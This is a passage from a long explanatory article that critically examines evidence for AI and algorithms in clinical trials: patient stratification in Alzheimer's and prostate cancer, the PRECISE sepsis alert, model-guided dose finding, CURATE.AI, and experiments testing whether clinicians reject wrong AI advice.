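On placebo, the slow group should have declined clearly more slowly than the rapid group, but its CDR-SOB score worsened by 2.21 points, compared with 2.74 in the rapid group. The two groups' courses over time did not differ significantly on that scale (p = 0.38), though they did on the ADAS-Cog13. Some of the drug's apparent benefit may therefore come from slow progressors on placebo doing unexpectedly badly.

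It is also unclear what the groups represent. By the end of the trial, 60% of the slow group on placebo had scores in the rapid range. *Solving the 'Goldilocks problem' in dementia clinical trials with multimodal AI* treats this as a sign that "slow" and "rapid" are mostly earlier and later stages of the same disease. Only 33% of the slow group on the higher dose had moved into the rapid range, which Vaghari and colleagues count as further evidence that the drug slowed the disease. But the drug lowers amyloid, the model's most heavily weighted input, so it could improve a patient's score without slowing their memory loss.

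### Why the next trial is still necessary

When a subgroup stands out after a failed trial, chance has usually contributed to the result, so the measured effect tends to be too large. Alto Neuroscience's antidepressant ALTO-100 is a cautionary example, although its marker was a memory test, not an AI score. In an early study, patients with the marker improved significantly more than those without it, and the company's chief executive said in The Pharma Letter's *Positive results for ALTO-100 in MDD* that it could now identify likely responders in advance. Alto then ran a placebo-controlled trial in people with the marker, and the drug failed to beat placebo, as BioWorld reported in October 2024.

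The researchers who reanalysed the AMARANTH trial argue that AI models that sort patients can still make the next trial smaller. They calculate that a new trial of slow progressors would need 82 people per arm, compared with 762 if it also included faster progressors. Zoe Kourtzi, the senior researcher, says in the University of Cambridge's *AI can accelerate search for more effective Alzheimer's medicines* that trials could also run faster and cost less.

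The figure of 82 assumes that the true effect is as large as the one seen in those 90 or so people. If it is half as large, the trial would need about 325 people per arm, which is still less than half of 762. Researchers would also have to scan more than twice as many people as they enrolled, since most of AMARANTH's participants were rapid progressors. The reply is a good argument for running a smaller trial, but not for prescribing the drug without one.

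### Hormone therapy for prostate cancer

There is stronger evidence for an AI model that predicts which men with prostate cancer benefit from hormone therapy. Adding hormone therapy to radiotherapy reduces the spread of the cancer, but it can cause hot flushes, bone loss and sexual problems, and most men's cancer would never have spread anyway. In *Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model for Hormone Therapy Use in Prostate Cancer*, Spratt, Tang and colleagues (2023) built their model from biopsy slides and clinical records from four finished trials.

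The model first learned to recognise tissue features from 2.5 million image patches, without any outcome data. It then learned to estimate how much hormone therapy would reduce each man's risk, using data from 2,024 men in two trials, one in which everyone had the therapy and one in which nobody did. The researchers set the cut-off so that about a third of men would be "positive", or likely to benefit.

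Comparing men from two different trials is a weak way to learn a treatment's effect, because the men may have differed in other ways. The test of the model was much better because it used a fifth trial, RTOG 9408, which had randomised men to radiotherapy with or without four months of hormone therapy. The researchers locked the model before applying it to this trial. They describe the two statisticians who ran the test as independent, though both worked for Artera, the company behind the model.

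| Cancer had spread to distant parts of the body within 15 years | With hormone therapy | Without | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,594 men | 5.9% | 9.8% | 0.64 (0.45–0.90) |
| 543 positive men | 4.0% | 14.4% | 0.34 (0.19–0.63) |
| 1,051 negative men | 6.9% | 7.4% | 0.92 (0.59–1.43) |

On these figures, doctors would have to treat about 10 men in the positive group to prevent one case of distant spread, compared with about 200 in the negative group. The benefit differed between the groups (p = 0.01), which is the key test. A significant result in only one group wouldn't have been enough to show this, because that can happen by chance when the drug works equally well in both.

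Spratt and colleagues conclude that more than 60% of intermediate-risk men could be spared hormone therapy, which goes a little too far. The confidence interval for men the model classed as negative includes both a 41% reduction in risk and harm. The model also didn't separate men by the therapy's effect on overall survival. The researchers attribute this to 78% of the deaths having other causes.

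Parker, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal artificial intelligence prediction of abiraterone efficacy*, used a locked model in the same way on men with very high-risk cancer in two STAMPEDE trials. The benefit of the drug abiraterone also differed between the AI's groups (p = 0.02). Both tests used data from finished trials, and *Advances in Precision Diagnostics and Personalized Therapeutics for Prostate Cancer* calls such studies promising but not yet fully ready for use, partly because stored samples may not represent ordinary practice.

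### Trials that act on the AI's grouping

The PROSTATE-IQ trial uses Artera's score to decide which treatments a man can get. Planned enrolment is about 120 men who need radiotherapy after prostate surgery. According to Targeted Oncology's *Phase 3 Trial of the ArteraAI Prostate Test Begins Enrollment*, the trial randomises low-risk men to six months of standard hormone therapy or to the drug apalutamide alone, and high-risk men to 24 months of standard therapy or to six months of standard therapy plus apalutamide.

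Clinical findings can override a low AI score but not a high one. According to a summary from ASTRO, the American Society for Radiation Oncology, a man joins the higher-risk group if his AI score is high, if his PSA (a blood marker of prostate cancer) is above 0.5, or if the cancer has reached his lymph nodes. The PSA and lymph node criteria can therefore catch a score that is wrongly low, but a man whose score is wrongly high could get 24 months of hormone therapy when he needed six.

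PROSTATE-IQ can compare treatments within each group, but it can't show that the AI put men in the right group, because it doesn't randomise any low-risk men to the high-risk treatments. BALANCE, which used a gene test instead of AI, avoided this problem by randomising men to apalutamide or placebo whatever their test result. Clinical Lab Products reports that among men with one tumour type, 72% on apalutamide avoided a rise in PSA, compared with 54% on placebo. Among the other men, 70% on apalutamide and 71% on placebo did.

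PRECISE, a trial at six hospitals in Atlanta, used an algorithm to choose fluids for people with suspected sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The algorithm sorts patients into four groups by matching their temperature, heart rate, breathing rate and blood pressure to the closest of four typical profiles. An earlier analysis had found that patients in Group D were less likely to die if they received balanced fluids, whose salts are closer to those in blood, instead of ordinary saline. PRECISE randomised Group D patients to usual care or to an alert prompting the doctor to switch from saline to balanced fluids.

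Bhavani, Holder and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Precision Resuscitation With Crystalloids in Sepsis (PRECISE) Trial* that the ethics board waived informed consent partly because doctors kept the final decision. A doctor could keep the saline order but had to give a reason. Morrison, Overley and colleagues (2026) report in *Development to implementation to evaluation* that the trial randomised 2,012 people and that doctors dismissed 26.3% of 1,378 alerts. The main analysis counts every patient in their assigned arm, so dismissed alerts make the arms more alike and any benefit harder to detect. Excluding patients whose alerts were dismissed would be worse, because doctors may have kept saline for the sickest.

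The trial is also too small to reliably detect a smaller effect than its designers planned for. The earlier analysis had put the reduction in deaths at 15 percentage points, but Bhavani and colleagues planned for a fall from 6% to 3%. If the true fall were from 6% to 4%, they would need 2,493 people per arm for the same 90% chance of detecting it, about two and a half times as many as they enrolled. Because PRECISE randomised only Group D, a positive result wouldn't show whether other patients would have benefited as much.

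A doctor who sees only the alert may be unable to tell that the grouping is wrong. Before PRECISE began, Morrison and colleagues ran the algorithm silently on 25 patients and checked its results by separate calculation. Four patients had missing vital signs, but the hospital's software had replaced the missing values with zeros and assigned the patients to groups anyway. The team changed the rules to skip such patients, and the next 25 checks all matched. A mistyped blood pressure would still go into the calculation unnoticed if it was a number.

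## Trials in which software or a device guided the dose

The sepsis algorithm in PRECISE steered doctors towards one of two fluids. Other software recommends how much of a drug to give. Cancer trials have used one such method, the continual reassessment method, for decades. It dates from 1990 and is ordinary statistics, not AI, but much as in newer dosing systems, a model recommends a dose and people decide whether to give it.

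### The continual reassessment method

The first trial of a cancer drug usually looks for the maximum tolerated dose. At that dose, a set share of patients, often 20% to 35%, have a side effect too severe to accept, called a dose-limiting side effect. Most trials look for this dose with a rule called 3 + 3. Doctors treat three patients at a time and raise the dose until someone has a dose-limiting side effect. If one of the three does, they treat three more at the same dose. If two do, they stop and settle on the dose below.

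The 3 + 3 rule uses only the results at the current dose. The continual reassessment method uses the results at every dose, as Wheeler, Mander and colleagues (2019), in *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method*, explain. Doctors first estimate the risk at each dose, and a model then adjusts the whole set of estimates as results come in. In one common version:

Estimated risk = (initial estimate)ᵏ

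The number k starts at 1. The statistician recalculates it after each cohort, a small group of patients who receive the same dose. If patients have more side effects than expected, k falls below 1 and the estimated risk rises at every dose. The statistician then recommends the dose whose estimated risk is closest to the target.

Suppose the target is 20% and there are four possible doses. As a precaution, the first three patients get dose 2 and the next three get dose 3. The table uses the value of k that makes the results so far most likely.

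| Dose-limiting side effects so far | Risk at dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Dose 4 | Recommended next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet (initial estimates) | 5% | 10% | 20% | 35% | – |
| 0 of 3 at dose 2, 1 of 3 at dose 3 | 5% | 10% | 20% | 35% | Dose 3 |
| 0 of 3 at dose 2, 3 of 6 at dose 3 | 15% | 23% | 36% | 51% | Dose 2 |

One side effect in the first six patients is about what the doctors expected, so the model's risk estimates barely change. After two more side effects, the trial returns to dose 2. None of the three patients who took that dose had a dose-limiting side effect, but the model now estimates the risk there at 23% because the bad results at dose 3 raise its estimates for every dose.

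Good results can lower the estimates just as fast. Wheeler and colleagues describe a leukaemia trial with five doses, from 0.5 to 6 mg per square metre of body surface a day. The first three patients took the lowest dose without a dose-limiting side effect, and the model recommended going straight to the highest. The investigators weren't comfortable with that and gave 3 mg. After one of the next three patients had a dose-limiting side effect, the model recommended 5 mg. Four of the 12 patients who took 5 mg had a dose-limiting side effect, which matched the trial's target of 33%, and that dose became the maximum tolerated dose.

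Many trials now forbid skipping an untested dose. They may also have a committee of doctors and researchers that meets after each cohort, reads a short report with the model's estimates, and can choose a different dose. Even so, only 92 of 1,712 early trials published between 2008 and 2014 used a model-based design. Wheeler and colleagues say one reason is a fear that doctors can't override the model.

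### How often committees overrule the model

Reviews of finished trials cover side effects more than how often a committee refused the recommended dose. *Tailoring dose escalation designs to early clinical development goals* (Lorand, 2017) reviews 46 dose escalations at the drug company Novartis that used a related model. The model held back the increase in 18 of them. In 11 others, the trial team slowed the increase because patients had milder side effects, which the model did not count. Lorand judges that in 10 of those 11, this kept the next cohort from a risky step above the maximum tolerated dose. This is the company's own account of its decisions, but it suggests that doctors on a committee can help by using information the model leaves out.

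Iasonos and Wages (2020), in *Impact of model complexity on adaptive dose-finding methods*, summarise a review of 53 model-guided trials. Dose-limiting side effects occurred in 18% of patients, below the average target of 26%, and 19% of patients received more than the dose that the trial eventually chose. In one of the three trials that went wrong, the doctors could choose from ten doses between 1 and 50 mg. The initial estimates put the risk at 30% for 50 mg and only 5% for 25 mg, so the model recommended 50 mg before anyone had taken the drug. The doctors started at 1 mg and worked upwards. None of the first 16 patients had a dose-limiting side effect, but then both patients on 25 mg did, and the model recommended 40 mg.

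If the model used the power formula above, its estimate of the risk at 25 mg was still about 15% after two bad results out of two. Iasonos and Wages blame the initial estimates, and in a simulated rerun with better estimates the dose never went above 25 mg. They conclude that the method needs no ad hoc rules to correct its recommendations. That may be true of a well-calibrated model, but someone still has to notice poor calibration.

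A model can also keep recommending a dose that is too low. Iasonos and Wages give the example of a trial seeking the dose at which 10% of patients would have a dose-limiting side effect. None of the three patients at the first dose had one, and one of the three at the second dose did. A model with two adjustable numbers instead of one would have recommended the first dose for the rest of the trial, whatever happened to the patients who took it.

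A count of how often a safety committee refused the model's dose would miss some of the committee's influence, because the committee can also change the data the model uses. In a trial of the drug rViscumin, patient 26 had a dose-limiting side effect at 4,800 ng/kg. The safety committee then reclassified an earlier patient's severe weakness as not dose-limiting, since it had cleared up the same day. With that change, the model estimated a 21% risk of a dose-limiting side effect at 5,600 ng/kg, close to the 20% target. The committee gave patient 27 that higher dose, so its decision would count as agreement with the model. The decision may well have been right, and 5,600 ng/kg became the recommended dose.

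The method is simple enough that reviewers can check its recommendations before the trial starts. A cohort of three patients can have only four results, from no patients with dose-limiting side effects to three, so two cohorts have 16 possible sequences of results and three have 64. Statisticians can work out the recommendation for each sequence, and doctors can look for any that seem absurd. Reviewers can't check most AI this way, because nobody can list every scan or blood test it might receive.

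### CURATE.AI

Researchers at the National University of Singapore developed CURATE.AI, which uses only one patient's data to look for the best dose for that patient, whereas the continual reassessment method looks for one dose that suits a group. The review *Artificial intelligence applications in oxaliplatin-based chemotherapy for colon cancer* points out that CURATE.AI isn't a conventional AI platform, despite its name, because it applies a simple curve that came out of earlier work with neural networks.

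The PRECISE CURATE.AI trial, which is unrelated to the sepsis trial, tested CURATE.AI on ten people with advanced solid tumours. All were taking the chemotherapy drug capecitabine, alone or with other drugs, to control the disease rather than cure it. The trial had no control group.

*Personalised, Rational, Efficacy-Driven Cancer Drug Dosing via an Artificial Intelligence SystEm (PRECISE)* (Tan, Teo and colleagues, 2021) sets out the protocol. Each three-week treatment cycle provides one data pair, consisting of the capecitabine dose and the level of a tumour marker. The marker is a substance in the blood that tends to rise as the cancer grows. The system needs at least three pairs to fit a quadratic curve. During this calibration phase, it recommends doses chosen to show how the patient responds. Afterwards, it recommends the dose with the best predicted response on that curve.

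The system can recommend only 50% to 100% of the standard dose, and a physician can narrow that range for a particular patient. After a severe side effect that doesn't involve the blood, its next recommendation must be lower. If no dose on the curve meets these conditions, the system makes no recommendation and the physician chooses the dose in the usual way. The physician can also reject any recommendation or choose a dose outside the range.

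### One recommendation, worked through

Suppose a woman takes 100%, 80% and 60% of the standard dose in her first three cycles, and her tumour marker falls by 8%, 10% and 4%. If x is the dose minus 80, divided by 20, only one quadratic curve passes through all three results:

Change in marker (%) = 4x² − 2x − 10

The curve's lowest point is at x = 0.25, which is 85% of the standard dose. The curve predicts a fall of 10.25% there, and 85% is within the physician's limits, so it is the recommended dose. If the patient had just had severe diarrhoea on 80%, her next dose would have to be below 80%, wherever the curve's lowest point was.

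A quadratic curve can pass exactly through any three such points, so a perfect fit doesn't show that the readings were right. If one blood test had shown her marker falling by 14% on the full dose instead of 8%, the curve would still have been falling at the top of the range, and the recommended dose would have been 100%, which is 15 percentage points higher.

The order of the doses also matters, because she took the lowest dose last. If her cancer was becoming resistant by then, that dose will look less effective than it is. CURATE.AI's developers deal with this by adding new results to the curve and recalibrating it when the patient's condition changes, but each new result takes another cycle.

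### What 97% acceptance means

Physicians accepted 97.2% of the recommended doses, and some patients' doses were about 20% lower on average, according to NUS Medicine's *Right patient, right dose, right time* (2025). The university calls the trial a potential shift towards personalised cancer treatment, but neither figure measures whether the patients did better.

The trial's design made lower doses almost inevitable. The system couldn't recommend more than the standard dose, and drawing the curve takes three different doses, so at least two normally have to be below the standard. The woman in the example averaged 80% of the standard dose during calibration, before the system had used the curve to recommend a dose. A lower dose may still be good for patients if it causes fewer side effects and controls the cancer for as long, but only a comparison group could show that.

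Interim figures suggest that much of the trial was calibration. Blasiak, Truong and colleagues (2022) reported in *PRECISE CURATE.AI* that nine patients had completed an average of 3.9 cycles. Calibration required three cycles, so the average patient had about one left in which the curve could guide treatment. Many of the doses that physicians accepted were therefore probably test doses, not doses proposed as the best for that patient.

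The acceptance rate also leaves out decisions made without the system. By January 2022 the physicians had made 40 dosing decisions. They considered a CURATE.AI recommendation in 27 and accepted it in 26. That is 96% of the recommendations they considered but 65% of all the decisions. The reasons for leaving the system out included a lack of time before the first dose and complex medical circumstances. Physicians would probably disagree with software most often in complicated cases, so excluding those cases makes the rate look higher.

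A high acceptance rate doesn't show that physicians reviewed the recommendations carefully either. The final rate of 97.2% would match 35 acceptances out of 36. If 4 of the 36 recommendations were unsafe and the physicians rejected only one of them, three unsafe doses would have reached patients. The acceptance rate would be the same if all 36 were sound and the physicians rejected one by mistake.

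Only three physicians used the system. The researchers said the physicians agreed with it so often because they had helped choose its data and limits, Borfitz (2025) reports in *AI Platform Could Aid Precision Dosing for Multiple Conditions*. That is a sensible way to build a dosing tool, but it means the software could rarely recommend anything these physicians had not already declared acceptable.

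Tan and colleagues designed the study to find out whether a randomised trial was feasible, and decided beforehand that physician adherence above 70% would be a good sign. It tested whether doctors would use the system. To test whether doctors would stop a bad dose, researchers have to know which recommendations are wrong, as they do in experiments with simulated patients.

### Two years with one patient

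The longest published use of CURATE.AI in the trial was in an 80-year-old man with Waldenström macroglobulinaemia, a rare blood cancer that produces too much of the antibody IgM. *Personalized dose selection for the first Waldenström macroglobulinemia patient* (Blasiak, Tan and colleagues, 2024) describes his treatment over 26 cycles of the drug ibrutinib. His physicians considered a CURATE.AI recommendation in 23 of those cycles and accepted it in 22.

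The case shows that physicians have to notice some problems themselves. In the ninth cycle the man caught COVID-19 and stopped taking ibrutinib, and his IgM rose quickly. His physicians chose the next two doses without the software, and the researchers left the results of all three cycles out of his curve because the infection could have distorted them. Later he had nosebleeds, and the physicians lowered the maximum dose the system could recommend.

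The physicians rejected only one recommendation, which was out of date. Because the patient's condition seemed stable, the researchers had started issuing recommendations for two cycles at a time, and by the second of those cycles the physicians thought he could tolerate a higher dose. In four cycles, they also changed his dose partway through, but the acceptance rate doesn't count these changes.

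Over the two years, the software recommended 22.3% less ibrutinib in total than the standard dose. But his physicians would have cut the standard dose anyway because of side effects, and the software's total was 11.6% lower than what they would have given. The software therefore accounts for less than half of the reduction in milligrams. From the 14th cycle onwards, its recommendations were mostly the same as the physicians' would have been.

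The man's IgM was 11.4% lower after two years, which counts as stable disease and is too small a drop for even a minor response. Blasiak and colleagues argue that his quality of life and haemoglobin matter more. He had needed treatment because of anaemia, and his haemoglobin rose from 6.5 to about 10 g/dL and mostly stayed there, which is a real improvement. But it had reached that level by the third cycle, while the system was still calibrating, so the rise was probably due to ibrutinib itself. One patient's results can't show whether the later adjustments helped to maintain it.

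### When calibration fails

High blood pressure and type 2 diabetes are far more common than Waldenström's, so a dosing system that worked for them could help far more people. *Preliminary insights into artificial intelligence guided dosing in hypertension and diabetes* (Sumner, Motani and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot of CURATE.AI at a Singapore hospital in which most patients never received a recommendation. The researchers recruited 18 of the 40 people they had planned for. Thirteen completed the study, three got past calibration, and two received recommendations that a doctor could use.

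The main problem was that most patients were doing well. The system needs data on a patient's response to three different doses, and people whose blood pressure or blood sugar is under control have no reason to change dose. Doctors were reluctant to change a treatment that worked, which seems right, because the change would have been made to calibrate the software rather than to help the patient. Some patients also had to restart calibration because their other medicines changed. The researchers suggest trying newly diagnosed patients, whose doses change more often.

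The recommendation could also depend on which measurements were used. For a 30-year-old man taking amlodipine for high blood pressure, systolic pressure (the upper number) pointed to 7.5 mg. Mean arterial pressure, an average that also takes in the lower number, pointed to 10 mg with clinic readings alone and 7.5 mg with home readings included. The researchers chose the dose that most analyses supported. His physician prescribed 7.5 mg at all four visits, but had received the recommendation first, so the prescriptions don't independently confirm it.

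For a 62-year-old woman taking a premixed insulin called Novomix, the system recommended 36 units a day based on one measure from glucose sensor data and 38 based on another. It could not recommend a dose from HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over several months, because her curve never fell below the target. The system would have needed a separate calibration for each of her two daily doses, so the researchers added them together and then had to split the recommended total by hand.

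Her physician prescribed 34 units at the first three visits and 38 at the fourth. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar, so the physician had good reason to prescribe less than the software recommended. The later increase might mean that the software's recommendation was right from the start, or that her needs had changed. The study wasn't designed to test which dose was better.

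The table shows how often physicians followed CURATE.AI, first as a share of the recommendations they considered and then as a share of all dosing decisions.

| Patients | Dosing decisions | Recommendations considered | Followed | Share of considered | Share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid tumours, interim results | 40 | 27 | 26 | 96% | 65% |
| Waldenström patient | 26 | 23 | 22 | 96% | 85% |
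| Man taking amlodipine | 4 | 4 | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Woman taking insulin | 4 | 4 | 1 | 25% | 25% |

The last two rows cover only the recruits who received a usable recommendation from the system. For the other 16, physicians had nothing to accept or reject.

### An AI that writes the prescription

Researchers in Tianjin, China, have tested what they call an autonomous AI agent to prescribe a drug that prevents severe acute graft-versus-host disease, in which immune cells from a transplant attack the patient's body. The patients in the trial (NCT05600855) had received blood-forming cells from donors who were only a partial match, which makes prevention especially important.

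Shen, Gong and colleagues (2025), from the same team, write in *Factors Affecting the Receptiveness of Chinese Internists and Surgeons* that the trial suggests physicians and patients can be receptive to such a system. Receptiveness, like the acceptance rate in Singapore, isn't enough to judge the agent. That would require knowing how many patients developed severe disease, how many took a drug they didn't need, and what happened when a physician disagreed. The paper doesn't report those results because it is a plan for a survey of more than 1,500 Chinese doctors, covering topics such as whether an AI's effectiveness matters more to them than their own autonomy.

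The team defines AI prescription in the video that introduces the survey. The AI considers the patient's details and chooses a medicine, and the prescription takes effect automatically if the physician thinks it is safe, reasonable and economical. By that description the AI isn't fully autonomous, because the physician can stop it, but it's unclear whether the physician has to approve each prescription or merely not object. If a physician on a busy ward never opens the prescription, the patient gets no drug under the first rule and gets it unchecked under the second.

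### The evidence from past records

Most research on AI dosing hasn't yet involved treating patients. In *Can artificial intelligence improve precision dosing?*, Alaqab, Alfaqeeh and colleagues (2026) reviewed 16 studies of drugs for which a small change in dose can make the treatment fail or become toxic. Eight were on the blood thinner warfarin and five on tacrolimus, which prevents the rejection of transplanted organs. Twelve of the 16 used only past records.

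These studies mostly measured how well a model predicted a dose or the drug's level in the blood. A common score is the share of predictions within 20% of the target dose. By that score, a prediction of 6 mg is a success if the target was 5 mg, although 20% too much warfarin every day could matter to a patient who bleeds easily. Alaqab and colleagues warn that good predictions don't necessarily lead to better outcomes, and found little evidence on bleeding or organ rejection. If the target is the dose doctors actually gave, a model can also score well by repeating their mistakes.

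### ROCKET AF and the faulty meter

Dosing software for warfarin would usually depend on the INR, a measure of clotting. In the ROCKET AF trial, which involved no AI, a faulty meter could give INR readings that were too low. The meter's maker, Alere, recalled it in December 2014, more than three years after the trial's main results came out.

If the meter showed 2.6 when a patient's true INR was 4.3, even a careful doctor with authority over the dose would have left it unchanged when it needed to come down, because 2.6 was within the target range of 2 to 3. Regulators later concluded that the fault had made little difference to the trial's results, but it was stored blood samples, not the doctors' review of each dose, that revealed how far the meter had been wrong.

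A faulty instrument would affect CURATE.AI less obviously. If a home blood-pressure monitor always read 10 points too low, the patient's whole curve would shift down by 10 points, but its minimum would stay at the same dose, so the recommendation wouldn't change. The curve might, however, dip below the target when the patient's real blood pressure did not. If the monitor started to read low halfway through calibration, the shape of the curve would change, and so would the recommended dose. A physician who looked only at the recommended dose would have no reason to object in either case, and would need a second instrument to find the fault.

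## Experiments on whether clinicians catch wrong AI advice

Unlike the CURATE.AI trials, experiments can show whether clinicians reject bad advice, because the researchers know the right answer for each simulated patient, old image or written case. In some experiments, the researchers write the bad advice themselves.

### Unsafe doses in a simulated intensive care unit

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 intensive-care physicians at Imperial College London. Each physician saw six simulated patients with sepsis in a room with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. The physician examined the patient and chose doses of fluid and noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure, for the next hour. A screen then showed an AI's recommended doses, along with four kinds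 of explanation. The physician chose doses again and said whether they would stop a machine from automatically giving the doses the AI recommended.

The researchers, not a real AI, wrote all the recommendations. In two of each physician's six cases, they recommended far too much or far too little of one or both drugs. One unsafe recommendation was to sharply increase noradrenaline in a patient with infected, leaking heart valves whose blood pressure was already high.

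Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or about 63 of 76. They also stopped 29% of the safe ones, about 44 of 152, so roughly four in ten of the recommendations they stopped were safe. Unsafe advice should be much rarer in a trial. If 50 of every 1,000 recommendations were unsafe and physicians behaved the same way, they would stop about 41 unsafe recommendations and 275 safe ones.

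Stopping a safe dose can be reasonable, because nobody knows the best doses in sepsis, and the physicians had chosen widely varying doses for the same patient before they saw any advice. But if investigators in a drug trial stopped more than a quarter of the safe recommendations, participants would get some doses chosen by the software and others chosen by their doctors.

According to the paper's abstract, 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe advice. That figure generously includes physicians who let the recommendation through but asked for a senior colleague's opinion. Physicians asked for help in 40% of cases before seeing any advice and in 57% after seeing unsafe advice. They asked for help with about 7 of the roughly 13 unsafe recommendations they let through, which is close to their usual rate, so many of those requests may have been about a difficult patient rather than a suspicious dose.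 Junior physicians asked for help more often than senior ones (70% against 28%), so the safety of their decisions depends more on a senior colleague being free.

Physicians changed their own prescription in 46% of cases after seeing the AI's. Noradrenaline doses shifted by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. If a physician first chooses 0.10, the AI recommends 0.50, and the physician stops that dose but settles on 0.18, the patient gets 80% more than the physician first intended. This would still count as a success in a log of stopped recommendations. However, the physicians most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion.

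Eye-tracking glasses worked for 19 of the physicians. These physicians looked at the AI's screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe, but they didn't look back at the chart, the monitor or the patient any more often. Physicians may not need to check further to reject an extreme dose, but they would need to check the patient's data to see why a subtler error was wrong.

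In one unsafe case per physician, the nurse also tried up to three times to change the physician's mind. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, then accepted an unsafe dose that they had meant to stop.

The 83% is probably an optimistic estimate for a real trial. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that using extreme doses may have inflated it. The false readings in ROCKET AF, by contrast, could look entirely normal. The physicians in the simulation also had no time pressure and no other patients waiting. Each made a single decision per patient in a session of about an hour, which is too short to get used to software that is nearly always right. The researchers had told them that the AI had never been tested on live patients, and asked them after every case whether they would stop it, a question that physicians on a busy ward would have to think of themselves.

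### Skin reactions to immunotherapy

*Human-in-the-Loop Large Language Model Framework* (Lu, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to flagging side effects in a trial. Immune checkpoint inhibitors, a type of cancer immunotherapy, often cause skin reactions that are hard to tell from rashes with other causes. Reviewers read the notes of 160 patients, covering up to about two years of treatment, and decided whether each patient had had such a reaction.

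Two reviewers worked unaided. Two others used a system built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, in which one AI agent drafted a yes-or-no answer from relevant passages and another criticised it. These reviewers saw the answer and the supporting excerpts before deciding. None of the four was a dermatologist, but a specialist had trained them. A dermatologist who specialises in cancer patients set the correct answers.

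| | Reviewers alone | Reviewers with the model | Model alone (a separate test on 100 patients' notes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 79% | 91% | 82% |
| Specificity | 87% | 92% | 88% |
| Agreement between the two reviewers | 76.5% | 92.6% | – |
| Kappa (agreement beyond chance) | 0.50 | 0.82 | – |

The published figures imply that about 35% of the patients had a reaction. Among 100 such patients, an unaided reviewer would miss about seven reactions and report eight that hadn't happened. With the model, the reviewer would miss about three and wrongly report five.

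Accuracy rose along with agreement, so the reviewers weren't merely sharing the model's mistakes. Higher agreement alone would mean little, as with AIM-NASH. If the model did as well on these 160 patients as in its separate test, and the reviewers changed none of its correct answers, they caught about half of the reactions it missed and a third of its false alarms. This estimate is rough because Lu and colleagues don't report how often reviewers accepted a wrong answer. Each group had only two people, so the assisted pair may simply have been better reviewers.

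The time saved is uncertain. Lu and colleagues write that the model cut review time by about half, but a figure caption gives 15 minutes per patient without it and 10 with it, a reduction of one third. Both results come from the reviewers' own estimates in a survey afterwards.

The task was also easier than an investigator's in that the reviewers could see from later notes how a rash had turned out, whereas an investigator has to decide on the next dose before knowing. An investigator also has to grade the reaction, which the study didn't test.

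### Ear images and five wrong answers

Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, asked 13 clinicians to diagnose 100 images taken through an ear endoscope. The main question was whether each image showed a perforated eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum or neither. Three months later, the clinicians diagnosed the same images again with answers from an AI. The AI's answers were correct for 95 of the 100 images.

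| | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with AI | Accepted the AI's answer when it differed from their first | Followed the AI when it was wrong (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 professors | 78.7% | 89.7% | 65.8% | 2 of 13 |
| 5 senior residents | 65.0% | 93.8% | 84.0% | 5 of 19 |
| 5 junior residents | 54.4% | 86.6% | 79.7% | 9 of 17 |

The last column covers readings in which the AI was wrong and disagreed with the clinician's first diagnosis, and the clinician's final diagnosis was either the AI's or the correct one. It suggests that professors resisted most of the wrong advice, while junior residents resisted only about half. But all the wrong advice was about five images, so using a few easier or harder ones could have changed these figures a lot.

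Across 1,300 readings, 384 wrong diagnoses became correct and 46 correct ones became wrong. In 33 of those 46, the AI's diagnosis matched the clinician's correct first answer, so the AI can't have misled the clinician. People's answers vary over three months, and this must also account for some of the 384 corrections.

With the AI's help, the clinicians were right in 90% of readings. The AI alone was right 95% of the time, so the clinicians would have done better by accepting all its answers. When the clinicians rejected the AI's answer, their final diagnosis was correct only 32% of the time. The comparison favours the AI, because the same two specialists labelled both the training and test images, and the researchers dropped any image on which the two disagreed. The clinicians also spent a median of three seconds on each image, with or without the AI, which left little time for careful checking.

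AI advice can introduce more errors than it corrects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tissue samples were above or below a 25% threshold, first alone and then with AI advice. They switched their answer to match the AI in 67 of 560 assessments, correcting 29 errors and introducing 38. Time pressure didn't change how often the advice introduced an error, which stayed at about 7%, but it seemed to make those errors larger.

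### A randomised trial of wrong language-model advice

Comparing the same clinicians before and after they see an AI's answer can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of considering the case a second time. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, planned a randomised trial that avoids this problem. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unaltered, and the other half got a set in which the researchers had put a clinically significant error into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

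In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians who received flawed advice scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points, averaged over all six cases, but only three cases contained planted errors. If the whole loss came from those three, it averaged about 28 points per case.

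NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the recommendations. The loss was therefore probably larger among those who read the bad advice. The training was evidently not enough to protect them, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

### Answering before or after the AI

There is limited evidence that asking clinicians to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's is an effective safeguard. Only one of these experiments, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), randomised the order. It gave 70 US physicians written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with theirs. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who saw it second scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance.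 Physicians who used only ordinary reference materials scored 75%.

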